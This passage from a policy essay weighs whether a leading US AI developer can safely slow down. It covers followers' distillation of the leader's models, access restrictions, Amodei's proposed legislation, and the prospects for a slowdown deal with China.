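Amodei's limit suggests the opposite view, that the leader has to protect its lead before it can safely give any of it up. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself, and for the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports, all on chips or chipmaking and none on distillation. If the derived share is anywhere near a third, leaving out distillation is a gap in the plan.

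However, a company that waits for effective restrictions may never slow down. Followers got around private controls throughout the summer, and Congress has not passed a distillation law. The half-speed example also suggests that "condition" is too strong a word. Even without restrictions, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month after a year at half speed, if the follower's progress did not depend on the leader. A four-month lead, which some of the 2026 measurements found, would not survive. Starting from that lead, a follower with a one-third share would draw level by the end of the year without restrictions, but would still be two months behind with perfect ones. So restrictions mostly affect how long a slowdown can last, and are a condition for one only when the lead is short.

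Access restrictions may also become less effective over time because, as 祁 (2026) argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, they push followers to rely on their own resources. A follower that succeeds at this depends less on the leader, so the leader would lose more of its lead if it later slowed down.

Every major American developer would need to take part in the slowdown. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Leicht warns that if a single major company refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as before. That company would also keep releasing better models, which followers could distill.

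Beijing's reaction is the hardest part to plan for. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", and the Chinese experts Qi quotes see both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and want Washington to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown. Under that approach, access restrictions are worth more as something to trade away than as a permanent barrier. But offering API access gives Washington little leverage while Chinese developers can still get much of what they want through resellers, and Washington would also have to persuade American companies to reopen services they closed for their own reasons.
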